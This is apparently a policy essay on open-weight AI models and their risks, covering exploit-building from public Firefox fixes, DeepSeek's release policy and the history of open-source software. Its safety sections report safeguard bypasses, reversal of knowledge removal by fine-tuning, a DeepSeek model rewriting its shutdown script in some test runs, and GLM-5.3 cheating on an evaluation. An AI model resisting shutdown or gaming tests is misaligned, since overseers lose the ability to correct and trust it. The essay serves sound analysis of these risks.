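When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, the new code is public for a while before it reaches them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit that delay. The model used the public fixes to build attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing power each. Users could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening the attacker's web page.

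Cornelißen reported in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) that the six releases were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October. After one instruction, the model worked without human help. Mozilla closed the hole in Firefox 159 on 27 October. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000, according to noze. The Firefox experiment shows how cheap such attacks have become, but the model started from public fixes, so Mozilla could remove much of this particular danger by delivering its fixes sooner.

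On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Its warning doesn't separate the harm that open weights added from the harm attackers could have done through resold access.

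### Evidence of danger from biology

The evidence that AI helps people make biological weapons is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some had help from AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

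The trial doesn't rule out a real effect, because so few people in either group finished that it was unlikely to detect a moderate difference in completion. In a pooled analysis, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026, and the participants were novices. A trained biologist might gain more or less from the same help.

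OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after studying the worst case for an open release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open models.

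In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treats its closed model as having crossed the threshold of being able to help significantly with known chemical or biological weapons. In November the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold, for novel weapons, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked just below Opus 5.5 on a general index at its launch. Anyone can already download a model of similar general ability to Opus 5.5, though the ranking doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro has the same biological skills.

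The evidence for the first step is good in the case of widespread cybercrime but much weaker for weapons that could kill many people. A cautious developer may not wait for proof, since it cannot take back released weights if the danger turns out to be real.

### Safeguards that survive publication

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the released weights include this training, but it is easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues report that in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques bypassed the safeguards on Z.AI's GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, and Amazon's researchers had bypassed the filters on Claude Fable 5 in June. But Anthropic could respond by adding a new filter for every user at once, which Z.AI cannot do for copies already downloaded.

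Some methods are designed to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have reversed the best of these by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Only one skilled team needs to do this, because it can publish the altered model for everyone else. But Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from attackers with enough resources to run the largest models.

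Removing dangerous material before training works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights without texts on certain dangerous areas of biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject and did no worse at unrelated tasks. A user could still supply the missing information in a prompt. Filtering out hacking knowledge is also likely to be harder, because finding security flaws takes much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

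If filtering worked reliably, a developer could publish a strong general model that lacked one dangerous skill. Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Reliable filtering would let developers avoid withholding whole models, but the missing skill would still be available only to those with a closed model.

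### DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on the evening of 3 December. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but, for the first time, set conditions under which it will not publish them. The policy covers four risk areas:

- **Cyberattacks**, mainly the ability to carry them out on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks**, meaning that a model makes such weapons easier to design, obtain or use.
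- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning persuasion or deception of large groups or of important decision-makers.
- **Loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model.

In each area, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do so, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough, as 赵 explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026). They assess open weights separately from access through DeepSeek's own servers. For open release, they must also test the model with the server safeguards switched off, as a downloader would run it.

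Switching off provider-side safeguards can change test results a lot. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without the safeguards and in 12 percent with them.

DeepSeek then compares the model with others and assigns it a level in each area. The table combines details from 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

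| Level | Capability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, risk reduction that still works after release, tests without safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
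| L3 | At least equal to the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek's red lines are outcomes it considers unacceptable, and it takes them from a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July. The required margin is the distance between the red line and the risk that remains after all safeguards. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can suspend the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

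The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can choose to invite outside experts. The company separates the people who test a model from those who manage its release, but it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full margin analyses. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether DeepSeek withheld a model because it was dangerous or because it was worth more as a closed product.

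Test results can also be misleading, because a model that cheats can look more capable than it is and be assigned too high a capability level. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 broke instructions during an evaluation by the security firm Irregular.

It is unclear whether the policy still applies. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, but did not explain why.

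### How the policy would apply to an invented model

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the levels don't depend on a model's overall ranking. As a hypothetical example, DeepSeek might train a new model and score it in each area on an invented scale from 0 to 100.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Closed frontier | Level |
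|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 48 | 50 | 65 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 58 | 55 | 66 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 62 | L1 |

The model is ordinary in two areas, but its hacking score puts it at L3. Suppose DeepSeek's analysts find that the margin is sufficient only for hacking scores up to 65. The company cannot publish this model, so it trains a version that scores 64 in hacking and is otherwise unchanged. That version is at L2 for both hacking and manipulation, and the committee can approve its release.

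Now suppose the closed frontier in hacking rises by 2 points a month. After a year it reaches 94, while DeepSeek's limit is still 65. The gap in hacking has grown from 6 points to at least 29, even if DeepSeek's open models have kept pace in mathematics, translation and everything else. A general index would hardly show this gap.

The policy also has the opposite weakness, because it limits DeepSeek only as long as its competitors are cautious too. If another developer published an open-weight model that scored 80 in hacking, a DeepSeek model that scored 78 would fall to L1 because it would no longer exceed the strongest open-weight model. It would then need only the usual safety assessment, even though its score would be well above the level at which DeepSeek's own analysts had found too little margin.

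### What closed developers withhold

Closed developers already keep some capabilities from most of their customers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. The selected organisations get an advantage. Fasano and colleagues write that those with Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before outsiders had a comparable model. Mozilla was one of them, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits its progress to both more capable models and better ways of directing them.

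Restricted models could also distort DeepSeek's comparisons. The company measures its models against the leading closed models available through controlled interfaces. If it cannot access the most restricted ones, it will compare its models with weaker rivals, and a DeepSeek model could reach L3 while still well behind the true frontier.

Companies keep other models entirely in-house. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematicians could read the proofs, but only OpenAI could choose the model's next problem.

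In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, as 刘 reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards.

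A pause in training gives followers time to catch up, but a pause in releases does not slow the leader's own research, and it keeps competitors from distilling the newest model. Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. After those 14 days, the company could use the model internally until its public release, however long that took.

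### How AI-led research could enlarge a private lead

A company can use its unreleased model to help build the next one. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

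*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments on eight open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If AI does a share f of the research work, and does it s times as fast as people would, the whole of the research goes faster by a factor of

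1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

With f at 26 percent, the factor can't exceed 1.35, even if the AI's share of the work takes no time. In a year, a leader at that speed would gain about four months on a follower that had no help from AI. If f were 90 percent and s were 10, the factor would be 5.3, and the leader would gain more than four years.

Real gains would probably be smaller, because experiments need chips as well as researchers, and Anthropic did not measure its 26 percent on a fixed list of tasks. Followers have AI too, so the leader gains only from the difference between its private model and the best one they can get. Withholding a model widens that difference. Faster progress would also make each month of lag mean a larger gap in capability.

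This could soon become urgent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), every author from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If the first company to build such a system did not release it, other developers would have to catch up using weaker tools.

### Whether one willing developer or a leak is enough

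A capability becomes public as soon as one developer publishes it, however many others refuse. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and open weights. If seven developers decided independently, and each had a 20 percent chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so is

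1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79 percent

When any member of a group can act alone, the one who worries least decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. AI labs' behaviour in the summer of 2026 fits this pattern. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American labs were delaying models over security risks while Chinese labs pressed ahead and tuned their open-weight models for security work.

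The seven developers do not decide independently, because one order from Beijing could stop them all. A developer willing to release a dangerous model must also be able to build it. Few companies have the chips to do so near the frontier, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have all become more cautious. With seven developers, there is still good reason to expect dangerous capabilities to become public eventually, but less reason to expect it within months. Open weights would then remain a check on the leading companies only because dangerous capabilities had spread to everyone.

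Someone could also leak or steal a closed model's weights. A public leak would have the same effect as open release, but a foreign government that stole the leader's best model would probably keep it to itself. The leader would lose its monopoly, and everyone else would face two powerful actors instead of one.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders need strong models too, and some can't get access to Mythos. Axios reported in August that, according to a new disclosure site, Z.AI's GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 considered critical or high severity. A small software company or a hospital can use the same models without asking anyone's permission. If attackers will get the capability anyway, withholding the weights mostly hurts defenders like these.

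For the next two to three years, experts expect AI to benefit attackers before defenders, though in the long run they expect it to find and repair flaws automatically, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). A researcher at the security firm Dream described an attacker who took nine hours to build a working exploit after a flaw became public. Defenders have to approve, test and install a fix on every machine, since an attacker needs only one machine without it. Finding more flaws can increase the short-term danger, because each published fix gives attackers something to work from, as Epoch AI's experiment showed.

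### How much danger one more release adds

Supporters of open weights argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do. Tse and colleagues agree that the added risk is minimal if a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and widely available. Marginal risk depends on which model the release is compared with. GLM-5.3 scored just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and anyone could already buy access to GPT-5.5, though with OpenAI's safeguards. But GLM-5.3 gave the public much more access than Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use.

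Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each release raises the expected harm by 5 percent over the one before, fifteen releases double it, although no single increase looks important. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review cumulative trends regularly. DeepSeek's policy requires its assessors to record a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. The comparison with the strongest open-weight model, which decides between L1 and L2, covers only the marginal contribution.

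### Staged release

Developers can also open a model gradually. The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 sorts open-weight models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk, including from altered versions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra measures | Restrict access or release the model in stages |
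| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

The zone depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after a determined user has altered it, and how well society can withstand the harm. The framework covers misuse and accidents. Unlike DeepSeek's policy, it leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

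GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Z.AI first gave the model to vetted security partners, then opened API access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The planned delay of about two weeks hardly changed the lag behind closed models and gave defenders little time. Two months later, Epoch AI was still able to build attacks on new Firefox releases with GLM-5.3.

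If a developer first releases a model's weights only to selected users, it is hard to keep them from spreading further, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 showed. The early stages of a release therefore have to run on servers that the developer or its partners control. This can let many people use a dangerous model, but they still depend on its developer, which can deny them access or shut the model off.

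Under the framework, a model that is too dangerous to publish today could become safe to publish later. Its zone depends partly on society's defences, so it could move into a lower zone once, for example, companies that make DNA to order screen every request. Publishing it would then still provide a check on closed developers, only later. But the framework sets no deadline for the final stage, and the developer decides when the defences are good enough. A company that profits from keeping its model closed would have good reason to keep judging them inadequate.

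## The historical record of open-source software against monopolies

Supporters of open weights often argue from the success of open-source software, whose source code anyone can read, change and share. The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the AI Race* notes that Zuckerberg, when promoting Llama, recalled how Linux had become the standard foundation for cloud computing and most phones. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) calls openness a longstanding counterweight to concentrated control in computing. Open-source software did take large markets from established companies, but in browsers and phones it also helped Google become the new dominant company.

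### Linux and Apache on servers

In the 1990s most large servers ran Unix. Companies such as Sun Microsystems sold their own versions of it on their own expensive machines, while Microsoft sold Windows for servers made from cheap PC parts. Linux, which Linus Torvalds started in 1991, was free, ran on the same cheap parts, and did much of what Unix did.

The research firm IDC tracked this contest. The 1999 figure in the table comes from Linux Today's *Infoworld*, the 2000 figures from Computerworld, the 2007 figures from IT Jungle (2008), and the 2012 figures from Internet News' *Linux Server Revenues Growing Faster Than Windows* (2012). The first two rows count copies and the last two count money, so the two pairs are not comparable with each other.

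| Period | What IDC counted | Windows | Linux | Unix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Copies of server operating systems | no figure | 25% | no figure |
| 2000 | Copies of server operating systems | 41% | 27% | no figure |
| Late 2007 | Spending on servers | about 36% | 46% together with Unix | 46% together with Linux |
| Early 2012 | Spending on servers | 50.2% | 20.7% | 18.3% |

Measured by server spending, Linux mostly replaced Unix. Unix alone had about 46 percent of the market during the dot-com boom, but by late 2007 Unix and Linux combined had that share. Windows overtook Unix at the end of 2005, according to Burt's *Server Slam* (2006), and kept growing. Linux therefore badly damaged the Unix business well before it did Microsoft much harm. These figures understate Linux use because they leave out free copies installed on machines that companies already owned. Since November 2017,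 all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have run Linux.

Apache, an open-source program that sends web pages from a server to browsers, competed successfully against Microsoft. In monthly surveys by the internet company Netcraft, Apache led from 1996 and ran about 70 percent of websites in late 2005, compared with about 20 percent for Microsoft's equivalent. It later lost much of its share to nginx, which is also open source.

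### Linux on the desktop

By IDC's count, Linux had 27 percent of server systems in 2000 but less than 2 percent of desktop systems, where Windows had 92 percent. Linux was just as free on desktops, but people wanted the programs they already used, and most of those ran only on Windows. Developers in turn wrote for Windows because it had the most users.

*Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter* (Pomeyrol, 2026) reports that StatCounter, which estimates market shares from website visits, put Linux at 6.12 percent of desktops worldwide at the start of December 2026. That estimate is unreliable, because StatCounter's figure for Linux rose from 3.81 percent in May to 8.76 percent in August and fell to 4.54 percent in September. Those changes are too large and too fast to come from people installing and removing Linux. Linux Magazine's *Linux Surpasses Double-Digit Market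 Share* quotes a more likely explanation for a similar jump in North America, which is that StatCounter moved previously unclassified traffic into the Linux category.

Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share for the First Time in Years* reports that Windows' share has also fallen, to 56.55 percent in June 2026, but much of the traffic that month was still unclassified. By any of these estimates, Linux has gained only a few percentage points on the desktop in 25 years.

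### Firefox, Internet Explorer and Chrome

Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 95 percent of the browser market around 2001. In January 2026, Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* credited the open-source browser Firefox with cutting that share to 55 percent "in just a few years". StatCounter's desktop figures show Internet Explorer at 55 percent in January 2010, just over five years after Firefox's release. Firefox had 32 percent by then and Google's Chrome had 6, so Firefox deserved most of the credit.

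The last column of this table gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, calculated from StatCounter's shares for all the named desktop browsers.

| Date | Internet Explorer, later Edge | Firefox | Chrome | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 65.4% | 27.0% | 1.4% | 0.50 |
| January 2012 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 28.4% | 0.29 |
| January 2016 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 57.8% | 0.39 |
| September 2026 | 14.6% | 6.0% | 65.7% | 0.46 |

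The browser market was competitive for a few years and then became almost as concentrated as before, with Chrome in Internet Explorer's place. Open code helped cause both changes. Google built Chrome on WebKit, Apple's open-source browser engine, which Apple had developed from a volunteer project. Google then published most of Chrome's code as Chromium, and Microsoft, Opera and Samsung now build their browsers on it. Together with Chrome, these browsers accounted for about 76 percent of web use on all devices in September 2026.

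Rivals can change Chromium, but they must reapply their changes each time Google releases a new version. When Google replaced the extension system that the strongest ad blockers relied on, makers of other Chromium browsers had to accept the change, maintain the old system themselves or build their own blocker. Mozilla also depends partly on Google, because most of its income has come from Google's payments to be Firefox's default search engine.

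### Android and Google's contracts

Android, Google's open-source phone system based on Linux, rose from 4 percent of smartphones sold in 2009 to 85 percent in 2016, according to the research firm Gartner. It mainly displaced Nokia's Symbian and BlackBerry. Apple had about 14 percent in both years, and by one estimate it earned more than 100 percent of the industry's profit in one quarter of 2016, because its rivals as a group lost money. In the last quarter of 2025, Android had 72 percent of sales and Apple had 24 percent, according to the research firm Counterpoint.

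Any manufacturer can use Android's open code without paying Google. But the app store, Maps and other services that customers expect are closed, and Google licenses them by contract. In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over three practices:

- Google required manufacturers that wanted its app store to install its search app and Chrome as well.
- It paid some large manufacturers and mobile networks to install no rival search service.
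- It barred manufacturers that used its apps from selling any device with an unapproved version of Android.

The third practice is the most relevant to open code. Amazon had made its own version of Android, and the Commission found that Google's contracts had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices that ran it. Amazon was free to alter the code, but its potential partners could not risk losing Google's app store. An EU court largely upheld the decision in 2022 and cut the fine to €4.125 billion.

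Huawei's experience shows the value and the limits of open code when a supplier cuts off access. After US restrictions in 2019 stopped Google from supplying its services for new Huawei phones, Huawei could still use Android's open code. Its sales outside China collapsed anyway, since few Europeans wanted a phone without Google's apps. In China, where Google's services were already unavailable, Huawei recovered. It now ships phones with its own operating system, HarmonyOS NEXT, which had 3 percent of worldwide sales at the end of 2025.

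### What antitrust action and new markets contributed

Open source was rarely the only force at work.

| Contest | Open source | Antitrust action | New markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Free software for cheap machines | Little effect on Linux's early growth | The web created demand for millions of servers |
| Desktop | A free alternative that few people chose | Limited Microsoft's conduct but left Windows dominant | Moved much computer use to phones |
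| Browsers | Supplied the code for Firefox and much of Chrome | Made it riskier for Microsoft to block rivals | Phones brought in users who had no Windows habits |
| Phones | Let many manufacturers adopt one system | May have distracted Microsoft, and later fined Google | Touchscreen phones made older systems obsolete |

The US case against Microsoft shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The government sued in May 1998, accusing Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, partly by driving out the browser company Netscape. Microsoft argued in its defence that Linux threatened Windows, according to Computerworld. The trial judge did not think Linux could escape a cycle in which users choose the system with the most applications and developers write for the system with the most users. Linux's tiny desktop share over the next 25 years suggests he was right. A closed AI company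 accused of monopoly could similarly cite Kimi K3 as a competitive threat, and a court would have to ask which of the company's customers could switch.

In 2001 an appeals court upheld the main finding against Microsoft but overturned an order to break up the company. Under a settlement that lasted from 2002 to 2011, Microsoft had to publish technical information and could not punish PC makers for promoting rival software. Firefox came out two years into the settlement. Most of its users downloaded it themselves, so the protection for PC makers probably helped it little. But without supervision Microsoft might have made Firefox work badly on Windows, so the settlement's full effect on Firefox can't be measured.

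Money also connects the two causes. In May 2003 Microsoft paid AOL, Netscape's owner, $750 million to settle a private antitrust suit. Two months later AOL pledged $2 million to set up the Mozilla Foundation, which released Firefox. In 2019 Bill Gates said that without the antitrust case people would be using Windows phones instead of Android. He had an interest in blaming the government for Microsoft's failure in phones, but his claim may have some merit.

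Servers provide the cleanest evidence that open source can succeed without help from regulators. Linux already had a quarter of the server market in 1999, before a court ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had broken the law. Europe offers some evidence that regulators can't keep an open competitor strong. From 2010 to 2014, Microsoft had to show European Windows users a screen offering other browsers. Firefox's worldwide share fell from 32 to 19 percent between January 2010 and January 2015. The screen evidently did not stop Firefox's decline, though worldwide figures cannot show what would have happened in Europe without it.

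### Where the profits went

Linux earned very little at first, even though it had a quarter of server shipments in 1999. ESJ's *IDC* (2000) reports that sales of Linux operating system software came to about $67 million that year, which Microsoft's operating systems business earned in about the first two and a half working days of January.

Idah argues in *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* that the largest fortunes went to companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, which no longer had to rent an operating system on somebody else's terms. Red Hat, the most successful seller of Linux and Idah's former employer, had revenue of about $3.4 billion in its last full financial year before IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out servers that mostly run Linux, took in about $25.7 billion in 2018.

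When one layer of a product becomes free, customers have more to spend on the layers around it, and companies that control a scarce layer can charge for it. With Linux, the scarce layers were data centres, customer data and popular services. Microsoft had once called Linux a threat, but by 2019 it was making money from cloud customers who ran more Linux than Windows.

The hosts' gains from open AI models already fit this pattern. Tech Policy Press expects power to move to the software around a model, which determines what the model can access, remember and do. A company could then dominate AI without owning the best model, much as Google controls most Android phones through its app store.

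### Licence changes at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis

Cloud companies can sell an open-source program as a service without paying the company that wrote most of it. Three companies whose programs were sold this way changed their licences in response, and others then created forks, which are independent versions that start from a copy of the old code.

| Company and product | Licence change | Fork | What happened next |
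|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic: Elasticsearch, a search engine | In 2021, dropped its open-source licence | OpenSearch, led by Amazon | Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024 |
| HashiCorp: Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers | In 2023, barred competing commercial services | OpenTofu, hosted by the Linux Foundation | IBM completed its purchase of HashiCorp in 2025 |
| Redis: a fast database | In 2024, dropped its open-source licence | Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle | Redis added an open-source licence again in 2025 |

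The new licences covered only new versions. Anyone could keep using and developing the last open version, and the forks gave users an alternative. That probably put pressure on Elastic and Redis to return to open-source licences. But the large cloud companies that Elastic and Redis had wanted to charge led or supported two of the three forks.

Moonshot's terms for large hosts resemble these licences, but a fork would protect Kimi's users less. Amazon's programmers could add features to OpenSearch week by week. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, others could fine-tune K3.1 Pro, but they would need a new base model to produce a real successor.

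### Economic studies of open source

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied Apache, Perl and Sendmail, and used existing theories of careers and competition to explain why programmers and companies give away work. They argued that programmers do it partly to impress future employers and peers, because everyone can see who wrote good open code, and that companies contribute when it helps them sell something else. They thought a company would be especially tempted to open its code if it was too small to compete or had fallen far behind the leader. Their explanations are drawn from a few cases and were not tested statistically, but they describe the behaviour of Meta and Baidu well.

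*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Pankaj Ghemawat, 2006) mathematically models competition between Linux and Windows. In the model, Microsoft sets the price of Windows to maximise profit over time, while Linux is free. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because users find faults and developers write applications. Microsoft can therefore charge less now to keep more users and earn more later. If both systems cost the same to supply and Windows starts with more users, Linux never overtakes it, however much Linux improves with use. Competition from Linux still lowers the price of Windows.

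Linux's prospects improve in this model if it is much cheaper to supply or if large buyers commit to it for their own reasons. That helps explain why Linux did so much better on servers, where companies like Google and Amazon installed it on huge numbers of machines. It also suggests that open-weight models have an advantage Linux lacked, because changing models can take one line of code. A closed model's large number of users therefore protects it less than Windows' did. The protection is stronger for assistants that store a user's history or come with office software.

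*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimated what companies would have to spend without open source. The economists combined data on the open-source code in companies' products with scans of millions of websites, then estimated the hours needed to rewrite that code and multiplied them by programmers' wages. Rewriting it all once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of the code it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, which the Open Source Initiative cites as the value of open source to its users.

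The $8.8 trillion estimate is about 2,100 times the first because it assumes that companies would rewrite the same code over and over, when they would actually buy most of it from a few vendors. It is therefore a poor estimate of what users save, and it doesn't measure how much open source weakens monopolies. The study's more relevant finding is that about 5 percent of the developers created 96 percent of the value to users, so even open-source software depends on fewer people than its reputation suggests.

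### How far open-weight models resemble open-source software

Linux grew through small contributions that were useful on their own. For example, a programmer who fixes a printer driver improves Linux for everyone with that printer. A base model, however, needs a single large training run, so donating 1 percent of the computing power achieves nothing unless others supply the remaining 99 percent.

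Developers also cannot combine improvements to a model the way they combine changes to code. If one hospital fine-tunes a model for radiology and another fine-tunes it for pharmacy, each changes huge numbers of weights, and nobody can read those changes to see which belong together. Averaging the two models' weights sometimes produces a model with both skills, but it can also damage both. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares an open-weight release to a cake without its recipe. A developer who thinks a model would be safer without text from Reddit, for example, has to train another model to find out.

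The Regulatory Review objects to Zuckerberg's comparison for a different reason, that Linux had no big technology company behind it. That was true at the start, but by 2001 Computerworld was reporting that IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Dell sold computers with Linux. Companies now pay for most work on its core. The important difference is that no single company can end Linux by leaving, because the others can continue from the same code. If Meta stops training open models, Nvidia cannot simply take over Meta's next one.

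Running costs also differ. An extra copy of Linux costs almost nothing to run beyond the machine itself, so c in the price-ceiling formula is close to zero for Linux but never for a large model. *If open source is to win, it must go public* concludes that open-source AI needs public infrastructure to deliver models as well as build them, which Linux largely did without.

The software cases are also weak evidence about the most serious kind of monopoly, in which a capability would let its owner overpower everyone else. They show that free alternatives can lower prices and let new companies enter a market, but none of them involved such a capability. Linux and Apache won where they were at least as good as the closed products, whereas open-weight models have to restrain the leader while being less capable.

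### Whether open source freed users or developers

Mozilla sees the fight over AI as a repeat of the fight over browsers, in which one company tried to control how people reached the web and an open community stopped it. In its January strategy, Mozilla argues that openness wins when it is the better deal, not because of its principles. Linux, Apache, the database MySQL and the programming language PHP together became easier to use than closed alternatives, so developers built the web on them. Mozilla thinks small models, businesses that want to avoid dependence and governments that want to control their suppliers could help open AI do the same, but it calls computing power "the choke point".

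In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, published in October 2026, Kelkar disputes what that earlier victory achieved. The free software movement wanted to give computer users freedom, but Kelkar argues that open source freed developers instead. The two groups largely overlapped in the early decades of computing, when users were mostly laboratories and companies that wrote their own programs. Bell Labs licensed Unix for between $150 and $800 to universities, whose researchers altered it to suit their work. Most computer users today cannot alter software, so access to source code gives them little direct control.

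Kelkar does not consider this a betrayal. He thinks the world changed while people kept sharing code, and that sharing came to serve different ends. He warns that supporters of open-weight AI also agree on the means but not on whom they want to free. Some researchers want an alternative to the large labs, and he quotes one, Ben Recht, complaining that small innovations on small models have no relevance or impact. Open weights can meet the needs of a startup that wants a cheaper supplier without meeting the needs of those researchers.

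The market shares support Kelkar on control. Billions of people carry a phone based on Linux, but few of them can change anything important about it. Firefox gave ordinary users direct benefits, including pop-up blocking and a real choice of browser, but by September 2026 it had less than 3 percent of web use across all devices. Mozilla has the better case on competition. Freedom for developers let small companies start without paying Microsoft or Sun, and even users who never saw the code gained from the cheaper services that followed.

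Mozilla's plan for 2026 begins with developers. Mozilla is building tools that would make starting with open AI models as simple as a single API call to a closed provider. If the plan works, a programmer could leave OpenAI in an afternoon, but the app's users would still have to accept whichever model the programmer chose.
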